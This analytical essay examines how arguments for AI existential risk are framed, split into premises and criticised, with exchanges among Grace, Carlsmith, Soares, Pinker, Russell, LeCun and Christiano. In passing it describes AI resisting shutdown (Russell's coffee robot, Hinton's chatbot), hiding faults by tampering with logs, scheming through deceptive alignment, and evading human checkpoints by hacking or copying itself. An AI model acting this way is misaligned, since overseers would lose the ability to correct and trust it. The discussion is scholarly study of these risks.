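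The same commenter thought the author had partly missed Grace's point. He thought she had good arguments that things will go well if AI improves slowly, but that the author had answered the claim that things will go well if AI never becomes dangerously capable. The author replied that they had not read her the way he did, and doubted that slow progress would help much, since AI might still deceive people or learn only to look good to them.

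### The same beliefs under two definitions

Jenner and Treutlein also disagree with Grace about the facts, so their exchange does not show how much the wording matters by itself. An invented example can separate the two. Suppose a reader believes the following about superhuman AI:

- There is a 0.3 chance that it will be strongly goal-directed. If so, there is a 0.8 chance that its goals will be bad.
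- There is a 0.6 chance that it will be weakly goal-directed, like Grace's tidying robot. If so, there is only a 0.0625 chance that its goals will be bad.
- There is a 0.1 chance that it will not be goal-directed at all.
- If its goals are bad, there is a 0.8 chance that it will overpower people, whichever kind it is.

The reader now applies these beliefs to Grace's three claims, first with a strict definition of "goal-directed" that covers only the strong kind, then with a broad one that covers both kinds.

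| Premise | Strict definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is goal-directed | **0.3** | 0.9 |
| If so, its goals are bad | 0.8 | **0.308** |
| If so, it overpowers people | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All three | 0.192 | 0.222 |

The 0.308 is a weighted average over the two kinds of AI: (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.0625) ÷ 0.9. Under the strict definition, the reader would say that the argument is weakest where it claims that AI will have goals. Under the broad one, the reader would say, without having changed any beliefs, that AI will almost certainly have goals and that the weak point is the claim that they will be bad.

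The totals differ by 0.03 because the strict version leaves out a route to catastrophe. A weakly goal-directed AI could still have bad goals and overpower people, and the chance of this is 0.6 × 0.0625 × 0.8 = 0.03. Adding this route to the strict version's total gives 0.222 as well.

Splitting a premise has a similar effect. If the reader splits the strict first premise into "developers will want AI that pursues long-term goals" (0.6) and "training will then make it strongly goal-directed" (0.5), the total is still 0.192, but the lowest number rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Identifying the weakest premise therefore isn't very informative without also stating how much that premise covers.

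Asking which discovery would change the reader's estimate is more informative. If the reader learned that all superhuman AI would be strongly goal-directed, both versions would give 0.64. If the reader learned that it would all be weakly goal-directed, the broad version would give 0.05, and the strict version would give zero until the reader added the missing route. In both versions, the estimate depends heavily on how strongly goal-directed AI will be, even though this doubt falls under different premises.

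### Long chains and small numbers

The number of premises can also affect the final probability if people estimate them carelessly. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the race into six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

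Yudkowsky used this case in a Facebook post to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He said people who multiply a list of stages tend to make three mistakes:

- They do not revise their beliefs enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. Someone who has won four stages is probably a stronger candidate than he looked at the start.
- They overlook other ways to reach the same result. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the post, adds that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to pass the last stage.
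- They prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

Multiplying the figures is correct if each one assumes that the earlier stages have occurred, but the later figures are difficult to estimate. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and people have three safeguards. Each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy, so at the start each has a 50% chance of failing. But one failure is evidence that alignment is hard, so the chance that the second safeguard fails rises to 82%. If the second also fails, the chance for the third rises to 89%. All three fail 36.5% of the time, almost three times the 12.5% that a careless reader would get by multiplying the three 50% figures.

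Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied a long list of probabilities to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied in his blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each probability already assumed the earlier steps had gone well. He had considered only one route to success because he thought it far likelier than the others. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting experiment, multiplied probabilities this way all the time. Silver's forecast shows that the mistakes can happen but not how common they are, and Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way goes too far.

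### Soares's answer to Carlsmith

Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* applies the criticism to the argument for AI risk. Carlsmith's report includes a shorter version with three premises: power-seeking AI becomes possible by 2070, aligning it is much harder than building a misaligned system that looks attractive to deploy, and the misaligned systems disempower humanity. Carlsmith's own figures imply a probability of about 5%. Soares gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then put quick estimates into the six-premise version and got 69%.

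The format caused the eight-point drop, since Soares was describing the same expectations both times. He thought that 77% was itself too low. But the format cannot explain most of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's. Carlsmith replied that he was more optimistic on many questions, including how hard alignment is, how fast AI improves and how competently society responds, so he had real doubts about several premises that Soares considered more than 90% likely.

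Soares also objected that Carlsmith listed conditions for catastrophe rather than for survival. If catastrophe requires six things and survival requires only that one of them fails, a reader who is unsure about all six will expect to survive. Soares gave an example that lists conditions for survival instead: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He said these were not his own numbers. He wanted Carlsmith to reconcile a list of conditions for catastrophe with a list for survival.

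Carlsmith answered that some events do require many separate things to happen, and that someone who predicts you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should have to multiply the probabilities. He thought an argument should be divided where the real uncertainties are, with any common cause of several premises made a separate premise. He offered the speed of AI progress and general competence as possible common causes, but saw little reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on how soon AI arrives. He also said he had been considering raising his figure for premise 5, because the worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may be much the same as those in which it disempowers everyone.

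Carlsmith's standard is better than a rule against long lists, but it leaves a lot to judgement. People who disagree about AI will probably also disagree about where the argument naturally divides.

### Bentham's Bulldog and the five ways out

The dispute started again after Yudkowsky and Soares published their 2025 book. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and listed five ways people might avoid catastrophe from misaligned AI. He estimated how likely each was to work if the ones before it had failed.

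| Way out | Works | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Present training methods align them well enough | 70% | 30% |
| People find better methods that do | 70% | 30% |
| AI causes a near miss, and people shut it down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The chance that all five ways out fail is 2.6%. He called even this figure insane, because it meant a person was more likely to be killed by misaligned AI than by a car accident. He also used the list to argue against near-certainty of catastrophe, since someone who thinks each way out is 90% likely to fail should put the chance of catastrophe at only 59%.

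Two of the rows are about alignment, and he gives each a probability of 30%. If he had combined them into a single premise, "the AI will be misaligned", its probability would have been 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and readers would have seen at once that his optimism depends mainly on that premise. Splitting it into two rows makes his optimism look more moderate.

Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three mistakes that Yudkowsky had described. Bentham's Bulldog had already replied to the general charge, saying that he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had failed, and that people also make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply at all. Harms answered that stating this assumption does not mean one has imagined those worlds properly. He especially criticized the blogger's claim that an outside view of each step shows considerable uncertainty.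 To show how this can mislead, he gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Each yearly estimate sounds cautious, but together they give a 63% chance of catastrophe. His example also shows that dividing an argument into steps can raise the estimate of risk as easily as lower it.

If present methods fail to align AI, the problem is harder than the blogger expected, so better methods should also look less promising. Suppose, for illustration, that he lowered the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 40%. The total in the table would triple to 7.8%. He would still be far from MIRI's view, but his conclusion depends a good deal on how much he should revise his later estimates after each failure.

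Harms also restated the stages, and Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the new wording was accurate. In this version, a near miss saves humanity only if people catch the AI doing something frightening, shut it down, ban such systems worldwide and then solve alignment before the ban ends. For the whole sequence to have a 60% chance, the four steps must average about 88% each, assuming the earlier ones. So although the list makes catastrophe depend on many conditions, this way of surviving also depends on many conditions, which is the possibility Soares had raised. Harms took another row to be about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a particular training method. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* pointed out that the blogger had used the term for present methods in general, and Harms conceded that this might undercut much of his reply on that point.

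Finally, Harms listed routes to catastrophe that the five stages omit, such as people using an obedient AI as a weapon, or one rogue system defeating many well-behaved ones because attack is easier than defence. Bentham's Bulldog had separately estimated the risk from other uses of AI at about 8%, so misaligned AI accounts for the smaller part of his total of roughly 10%.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* explains that someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes to catastrophe, then adds them up, will get a total that is much too large. Ten routes at 5% each add up to 50%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40%, because some could occur together, and if each really has a 2% chance, it is only about 18%. The post also observes that people seldom do the sum and usually just say that there are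 many ways for things to go wrong.

### Two premises and four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the whole argument to two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

They then describe four "survival stories", each of which makes one premise false. In two of them, premise 1 fails:

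- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.

In the other two, premise 2 fails:

- **Alignment:** the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so.

Grace's claims do not correspond one-to-one with these premises. Cappelen and colleagues use "extremely powerful" to mean having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so part of her question about whether AI could overpower people belongs to premise 1. Her doubts about goal-directedness and bad goals both become reasons to think AI will be aligned. A critic who thinks useful AI will not be strongly goal-directed would therefore reject the first claim in Grace's argument but the second premise in this one.

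Other familiar claims no longer serve as premises. In Carlsmith's argument, instrumental convergence is the main reason to expect power-seeking, so refuting it seriously weakens the argument. When Rory Svarc objected that a desire for power need not lead an AI to destroy humanity, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they were sympathetic. For their purposes, instrumental convergence only has to lower the probability of alignment by a few percentage points.

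Cappelen and colleagues chose this form partly so that critics, who usually point out that stories of destruction are speculative, would have to explain how humanity will survive. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on the journal version, Kate Vredenburgh notes that the usual debate assumes survival and looks for threats to it, while Cappelen and colleagues assume destruction and look for ways out. Changing the starting point provides no evidence for either side, but it shows that a critic who rejects the argument is also making a prediction. Each survival story has problems. A ban would need worldwide agreement, although every country would gain by ignoring it. Oversight would have to work for the next few thousand years, the period the paper considers. To have a 90% chance of surviving 2,000 years, humanity would have to keep the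 risk of destruction to about 0.5% per century.

The choice of period therefore moves the weak point too. Over a few decades, a critic can plausibly say that AI will not become powerful enough. That claim is much harder to believe over thousands of years, so the critic has to rely more on the argument that alignment and oversight will work.

To estimate the danger, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails, assuming the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of working, the danger is 6.25%. Their imaginary "alignment fan" puts the chances of the stories working at 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order above, which makes the danger 21.6%. For a strong optimist who puts each at 90%, it is 0.01%. They argue that an optimist must be unreasonably confident to rule out a significant risk. For example, someone who thinks the two plateaus together have an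 80% chance of working needs at least a 75% chance of surviving through alignment or oversight to keep the total danger below 5%.

This is less demanding than it sounds. A reader who gives alignment a 50% chance, and oversight a 50% chance if alignment fails, reaches exactly 75%. Few people would call either figure unreasonable. Their calculation supports the claim that the risk is hard to dismiss, but not that an estimate of a few percent requires extreme optimism.

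Leonard Dung suggested that Cappelen and colleagues had missed stories in which many superintelligent systems exist and aligned ones restrain the others. They agreed to add this as a fifth story and accepted that their method gives only an upper limit on the risk. They compared it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for not coming. The list may be incomplete, but it usually covers most of the likely reasons. They also said that their division is useful but not the only correct one.

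A reader who answered "50%" to every question would get very different results from the versions discussed so far:

| Version | Questions | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Cappelen and colleagues' two premises | 2 | 25% |
| Grace's three claims | 3 | 12.5% |
| Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories | 4 | 6.25% |
| Bentham's Bulldog's five ways out | 5 | 3.1% |
| Carlsmith's six premises | 6 | 1.6% |
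| Soares's three conditions for survival | 3 | 87.5% |

Part of the spread is justified, because the versions cover different periods and kinds of catastrophe. But two of the rows describe the same argument by the same people. Someone who gives each survival story a 50% chance must give each of the two premises only a 25% chance, so it is inconsistent to answer "50%" in both forms. Working through an argument in two forms is a good way to find such mistakes.

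### Which doubts survive the change

A judgment that one premise is the weakest often does not hold once the argument is restated with different premises, as the invented reader shows. Objections to a particular wording have the same problem. Showing that AI will not be a utility maximiser, or that an AI slightly smarter than a person could not defeat a society, damages the versions that assume otherwise, but a proponent can replace the premise. Garfinkel's doubts about a sudden jump are limited in the same way, since several later versions do not assume one.

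Doubts about facts are much more likely to remain when the premises change. One such doubt is whether useful AI will pursue its goals hard enough to make small errors in them disastrous. It applies to Grace's first claim, Jenner and Treutlein's hard objectives and the alignment story, so evidence about it should change the estimate in every version.

Doubt about whether people will detect and correct faults before the damage is permanent also appears in different versions of the argument. In Jenner and Treutlein's, it is the question of when trial and error stops working. In Carlsmith's, it is the gap between a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of all control, and in the blogger's, it is the 60% for a successful shutdown. It affects both oversight and the chance of a ban. Soares expects society to waste any warning, as he thinks it did with Covid, while Carlsmith expects that a rogue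 AI that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds, but thought AI was unlikely to be capable of that much harm without being capable of killing everyone. Rearranging the premises cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how AI abilities will grow.

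## Whether critics attack positions no proponent holds

A critic can choose which version of an argument to attack, as long as somebody defends that version. Proponents of the argument for existential risk often complain that critics attack a version nobody defends, and critics answer that proponents disown whatever comes under attack. Four questions help to judge a particular case:

1. Does the critic name a proponent who holds the position?
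2. Can one quote that proponent stating it?
3. Did the argument for existential risk depend on it?
4. Did proponents still hold it when the critic attacked?

A critic who names no proponent makes only a small mistake if the position is easy to find in print. The third question, whether the argument depends on the position, matters most, because if it doesn't, refuting the position doesn't refute the argument.

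### A drive to dominate

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks people who fear AI confuse intelligence with ambition. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think* (2015). In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), he argued that human reasoning comes with a taste for dominating rivals because natural selection is a competition, and that a designed machine need not have that taste. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador similarly argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never evolved, so it has no survival instinct to make it want to dominate.

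Pinker named two people who took the danger seriously, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. But in the remarks he quoted, that AI is "more dangerous than nukes" and could "spell the end of the human race", neither mentioned a drive to dominate. LeCun and Zador named only HAL and Skynet, the murderous computers of two film series. By then Omohundro and Bostrom had explained how a machine might seek power as a means to some other goal, without any drive to dominate. Proponents also accept Pinker's main premise, that intelligence does not determine goals. Pinker knew this by 2020, when, in a conversation with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, he called the orthogonality thesis a "fancy-schmancy way" of stating an old distinction of David Hume's (Future of Life Institute, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*, 2020).

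Russell had put the missing argument to LeCun in 2019, when they discussed the article online. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off. Leaving the person alone is then worth 0.99 on average and pressing the button is worth 1, so a robot that maximises its reward presses the button, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving.

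LeCun replied that he had understood this argument all along, and that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. In the example, a penalty of 0.02 for pressing the button would be enough to protect the person. He compared a machine without such penalties to a car without brakes. Russell thought that designers could not foresee every harm. He cited LeCun's employer, Facebook, which had once maximised clicks and later stopped, as evidence that capable engineers do choose wrong objectives. LeCun took the same history to show that engineers can correct them. Bengio suspected that a 99.9% chance of solving the problem would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

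This was a serious dispute, but it differed from the one in the article. LeCun and Zador had written in Scientific American that AI would have no motive to take over. In the discussion, LeCun accepted that a badly designed AI might acquire one, and counted on designers to prevent that. Alex Turner, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, doubted that the exchange had changed many minds and thought it might confuse a newcomer.

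Pinker addressed the survival argument in 2020, calling it fallacious because an iPhone does nothing to stop its owner dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings. These examples do little to rebut an argument about machines that plan ahead, because a phone makes no plans and a bee's death serves its colony. An AI might likewise accept its own destruction when that served its goal, and resist it otherwise.

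Russell accused Pinker of putting up "one straw man after another" and said that Bostrom's paperclip story was a thought experiment, not a forecast. Pinker answered that he had taken one of his examples, an AI that gives people tumours in order to find a cure for cancer, from Russell's book. Pinker was right that the scenario was in print, but Russell's complaint was also right, because he had used the scenario to show how an innocent-sounding goal can go wrong. Russell said in the same conversation that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity.

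Pinker also had an objection to such stories that does not depend on a drive to dominate. He thought an AI clever enough to rewire brains would be clever enough to understand what people had meant. But this is hard to reconcile with his first objection, because if being smart is not the same as wanting something, an AI could understand people's wishes and not want to carry them out.

Some proponents invite the misreading. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes how Hinton summed up a test in which a chatbot learned that its owners would shut it down: "They want to survive like we do." When the journalist asked whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, Hinton gave the argument from subgoals. Someone who heard only the first remark could fairly have thought he meant an instinct. Other critics address the published argument. Human Progress' *Why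 HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* names instrumental convergence and replies that properly designed AI has conditional goals under outside control. This is also LeCun's answer, but the two sides dispute whether people will design AI properly.

### Illustrations or evidence

Critics of evolution analogies and counting arguments quoted Yudkowsky, Soares and Carlsmith by name. A proponent can still reply that the analogies and counts were only illustrations, so refuting them doesn't refute the claim. One way to test this reply is to remove the analogy and see how much support the claim still has.

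Sometimes an argument that uses evolution as an example doesn't depend on it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quoted a passage from MIRI's 2017 technical agenda. According to the agenda, people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction "do not suddenly decide that contraceptives are abhorrent". The agenda uses this to show that an AI could work out its designers' intentions without adopting them. The point holds without the example, because knowing what someone wants is different from wanting it too.

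Yudkowsky used evolution differently in *AGI Ruin*. He argued that training a system on an exact objective does not make it pursue that objective, and cited human evolution as "the only case we know about". He also thought there were theoretical reasons, but human evolution was his only observed example. The argument is weaker without it, so critics were entitled to ask how closely evolution resembles training.

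Proponents also used counting as more than an illustration. In the online material for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI would pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue because "there are many ways to perform well in training." The claim that a good outcome is "vanishingly unlikely" needs a strong reason behind it. Without this one, the book's other points support the view that training may fail, but not that it almost certainly will.

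Carlsmith is harder to criticize, because he used evolution only loosely and did not accept the strict counting argument. A critic who refuted only the strict version would be repeating what he had already written. But his 25% estimate relied partly on the hazy version, so Belrose and Pope were right to attack that version as well.

### Understanding human values and specifying them

A popular complaint against MIRI is that its researchers predicted AI would fail to understand what people want. GPT-4 plainly does understand, critics say, so the researchers should admit that alignment is easier than they thought.

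Barnett begins his post by asking readers not to attribute this complaint to him, though they sometimes do. He agrees that MIRI never thought AI would be unable to understand human values. His claim is about a different problem, which MIRI called value identification or value specification. To solve it, someone must obtain an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is by human standards. An AI could understand human values without providing such a function, since it might lie or stay silent. Because GPT-4 gives reasonable answers when people ask it which outcomes are good, Barnett concludes that this problem looks easier than MIRI had said, though he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about the answers.

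MIRI's old texts don't support the popular complaint that it expected superintelligent machines to misunderstand human values. Critics often cite Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which someone uses a device called the Outcome Pump to get their mother out of a burning building. The device makes whatever outcome its user specifies more probable. The user specifies a greater distance between the mother and the centre of the building, and the building explodes and throws her body into the air. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected that the example isn't about an AI, and that he had never expected superintelligent machines to have trouble predicting human values. The essay supports him. The device has no mind and doesn't take instructions in English, so it cannot misunderstand anyone. Yudkowsky was arguing that human values take a great deal of information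 to describe, and that someone would have to get all of it into an AI's goals.

MIRI's agenda also states clearly that building a system clever enough to figure out the intended goals would not be enough. Soares has written that most of the problem is pointing a powerful AI at any chosen goal at all. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, titled a 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

But these researchers also said that specifying the goal would be hard, as Barnett claims. In a 2017 talk, Soares retold the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because Mickey told it to fill a cauldron. He called this "pretty realistic" for fictional AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. In 2016 he wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". The agenda says that writing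 out the operators' full intentions is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", and proposes that AI should learn them instead. Barnett likewise reads Bensinger's essay as warning that an AI would follow the function it had been given too exactly. So MIRI expected difficulty both in specifying the goal and in getting an AI to care about it, and anyone who now says it worried only about the second is overlooking the first.

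The researchers also misjudged the timing. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has since acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does before it could match people at science in general, and that this changed some of their views.

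Barnett's evidence is still narrower than his conclusion. He defines the problem as finding a function that an AI can optimise safely, and GPT-4's good answers to ordinary moral questions don't show that it has one. An AI that optimised it could exploit the rare cases that the function misjudges, as Jenner and Treutlein argued in reply to Grace. Yudkowsky also argued that even a perfect judge of outcomes wouldn't solve much, because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue what the judge approves. Barnett is right that having such a judge would at least reduce alignment to that one problem, but the 2025 book's argument depends on that remaining problem, so his finding barely weakens the argument MIRI makes now. He said himself that MIRI's present arguments matter far more than those of ten years ago.

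### Answering one mechanism out of three

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in a 2022 essay against the idea that AI systems with long-term goals would take control from people. They doubted that AI would have much advantage over people in long-term planning, partly because the world is hard to predict. If the advantage were small, developers would have little reason to train AI to pursue distant goals.

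Paul Christiano replied that they had addressed only one way an AI might come to have such goals. He described two others, neither of which requires developers to want a long-term planner.

In the first, developers train an AI to write software and reward it when the software seems to work. The AI learns to hide faults, for instance by tampering with logs. Months later the developers discover some of the tampering and train the AI not to do it. This may make the AI honest, or it may teach the AI to look further ahead and hide its tampering for longer. Christiano supposed that 5% of AI systems start with long-term goals and the other 95% tamper whenever they see a short-term opportunity. If training removed 90% of the short-term tamperers and none of the others, the share with long-term goals would rise to about a third. He roughly guessed that there was a 40% chance of a significant problem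 with tampering if developers kept using the methods of the time.

The second mechanism is deceptive alignment, or scheming by an AI that happens to have acquired a long-term goal. Christiano estimated about a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem that simple fixes would not solve.

Edelman accepted that the deception story was plausible, though speculative. He said deception would have to happen extremely consistently to undermine the essay. Christiano agreed that inconsistent deception would be much better, but thought it would still cause trouble if people could not tell which systems were deceptive.

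Some proponents do hold the position Barak and Edelman attacked. Grace lists the usefulness of goal-directed systems as a reason to expect them, and MIRI holds that solving long problems is much the same as pursuing a goal. But the essay wrongly treated one mechanism that could produce goal-directed AI as the only one. Edelman's demand for consistency would have made a good second half of the essay, because it raises the question of how often the other mechanisms would have to occur.

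### Two sides that feel misread

In the dispute over whether AI is a normal technology, each side describes the other inaccurately in places. Narayanan and Kapoor restate the argument for existential risk as a causal chain that leaves out the AI's goals. They complain in their guide to AI as Normal Technology that the reply by Scott Alexander and his colleagues "mostly talks past us".

They give two main examples. Alexander treats recursive self-improvement as the central disagreement, but their essay hardly mentions it. They admit they could have been much more explicit about why they said so little about it. They also object to his remark that evolution on the savanna gave people no particular reason to become perfect forecasters, because their essay had denied that biology sets the limits of human ability.

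The second complaint is only partly fair. The reply does discuss biology, but it also describes how forecasting tools improved, and it credits Narayanan and Kapoor with identifying teams with simple tools as the state of the art. The AI Futures Project quotes them at length and attributes six theses to them. Its label for the third, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", is close to the guide's own wording, which is that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

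The last two theses are less clearly Narayanan and Kapoor's. One is that policymakers should give low priority to speculative risks, though the AI Futures Project concedes that the essay doesn't explicitly recommend this. The other is that nobody should prepare for risks that are too distant. To argue against it, the project infers from an analogy with industrialisation and electrification that Narayanan and Kapoor expect a delay of perhaps 50 to 100 years. It calls this "our guess at their position, not a real estimate they’ve made". Narayanan and Kapoor used the analogy to show how hard it is to foresee later technologies, and it didn't imply a date.

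But the project had asked for dates and received none. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that detailed scenarios for particular years make sense only within the other side's worldview. They may be right not to make forecasts they do not believe in, but they cannot then expect opponents to describe their timeline accurately. They declined to answer Alexander point by point because they feared talking past him in turn, and preferred moderated conversations, where each side can ask what the other means. They were also working with the AI 2027 team on a joint statement about what the two groups agree on.

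### When every target moves

Critics of the argument for existential risk face a similar difficulty, because proponents disagree with one another and change their minds. If a critic refutes Bostrom's claim about an early lead, or the idea that AI will be a utility maximiser, proponents will reply that later versions of the argument need neither. Adamczewski was already recording replacement arguments in 2019. That reply may be true, but if proponents can always point to a different version, no refutation will count against the conclusion.

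A position that a proponent never held is different from one they have given up. When Yudkowsky says that he never expected AI to misunderstand human values, the old texts support him, and he owes the critics no explanation. Anyone who has given up a premise should say how much of their confidence depended on it and what supports that confidence now. Bensinger came close to this when he conceded the mistake about language. Russell did less when he told Pinker that he knew of no serious thinkers who worried about a will to dominate, because critics cannot check a statement about what serious people think the way they can check a book.

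Critics can make such replies harder by saying whose version of the argument they are refuting. "This defeats Bostrom's argument" is a narrower claim than "this defeats the case for AI risk" and much easier to establish.

### Restating the critics

Opponents can also misstate critics' positions. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rewrote three of the critics' arguments that are common in the press as premises and conclusions. They concluded that none gives a compelling reason to pay less attention to existential risk.

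According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as bias and misinformation, by encouraging investment, letting technology executives dominate policy and focusing politicians on the future. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for these effects, though they allowed that some distraction was possible. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the investment, and noted that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills about deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

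The argument from human frailty is that AI threatens humanity only through familiar human failings, so people can reduce the danger by correcting those failings without studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers working separately might each act reasonably and still produce something dangerous together. If a defender counts that as a failing too, then every technological harm comes from human failings, and the argument is too general to guide action.

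According to the checkpoints argument, an AI could become dangerous only if people built it, gave it control of resources, automated the whole economy, let it have weapons and failed to switch it off, and they could stop it at any of these points. Swoboda and colleagues think that a superintelligence could get around all the checkpoints after the first, for example by hacking into weapons systems or keeping copies of itself. Stopping at the first would require people to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

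The first two arguments are about priorities. Both could succeed even if all of Carlsmith's premises were true, so refuting them does not make those premises more likely. The checkpoints argument bears on the risk, but the formal version concludes only that humans have the *ability* to prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and wrote the last part of their book to persuade people to use that ability. Eric Schmidt, then Alphabet's executive chairman, went further and expected people to notice and act when he asked in 2016, "Don’t you think humans would notice this happening?"

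Swoboda and colleagues say they did not aim to represent particular critics' beliefs accurately. They note in a footnote that Schmidt had changed his mind by 2023, at least about malicious use of AI. They also wrongly describe the scenarios of Carlsmith, a proponent, as ultimately leading to extinction, although he counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if people survive.

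### Verdicts

| Position under attack | Can one quote someone for it? | Did the argument depend on it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have an urge to dominate (Pinker; LeCun and Zador) | Not from the people they named | No | The articles attacked a straw man, but the later debates addressed the real argument |
| Evolution and counting show that training will go wrong (Pope, Belrose and others) | Yes | Yes, for near-certainty | Fair to Yudkowsky and Soares; fair to Carlsmith only on the hazy argument |
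| AI will not understand human values (popular complaint) | No | No | A straw man |
| Specifying human values will be hard (Barnett) | Yes | Partly, but much less by 2023 | Fair as history, but weak against the present argument |
| Developers will train AI to plan for the long term (Barak and Edelman) | Yes | No, it was one route among several | A real position, but an incomplete refutation |
| Capability leads to power, and power to loss of control (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Yes, but with reasons that they omit | Yes | Fair as an outline, but it lacks the AI's goals |
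| The six theses of the normal technology view (AI Futures Project) | Four clearly, two by inference | Yes | Mostly fair, apart from the guess about dates |
| Three popular arguments against existential risk (Swoboda and colleagues) | In outline | Yes | A useful test of the logic, but a poor guide to what individual critics believe |

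## What AI systems now show about each disputed premise

Grace followed each of her objections with a short description of how the world might look if that objection were right. She published these descriptions in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so readers can now compare them with what happened. But Grace also wrote that "present systems aren't the concern". Her objections are about superhuman AI, and the world may resemble one of her reassuring descriptions only because AI isn't yet capable enough to make it false.

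When events so far match what an objection predicts, the match is strong evidence for the objection only if it would have been unlikely had the objection been wrong. For example, a reader might give an objection a 50% chance of being right, and think that events so far had a 90% chance of happening if the objection is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. The match should then raise the reader's confidence only slightly, from 50% to 60% (0.45 ÷ 0.75).

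Eight of the pictures are specific enough to compare with late 2026:

| Grace's picture | Claim it would weaken | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output | AI will be goal-directed | Wrong about AI companies, which want agents |
| Agents pursue their aims much as an employee would and rarely do anything shocking | AI will be goal-directed | Mostly right, with serious exceptions |
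| People who train an AI to share their values usually succeed, as far as they can tell | Its goals will be bad | Right on some tests, wrong on others |
| Agents care about near-term results and have no reason for long schemes | Its goals will be bad | Fits the known incidents, which reveal little about hidden goals |
| People give jobs that need trust to other people with AI tools | It will overpower people | Right about the top decisions, less so about the work beneath them |
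| AI thinking is at first a tiny share of all thinking and takes decades to dominate | It will overpower people | Too slow for at least one AI company |
| AI speeds up AI research about as much as other technologies have sped up their own progress | It will overpower people | AI companies report different things |
| Powerful organisations with imperfect goals cause problems that people can keep under control | The whole argument | Right so far |

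### Whether useful AI pursues goals

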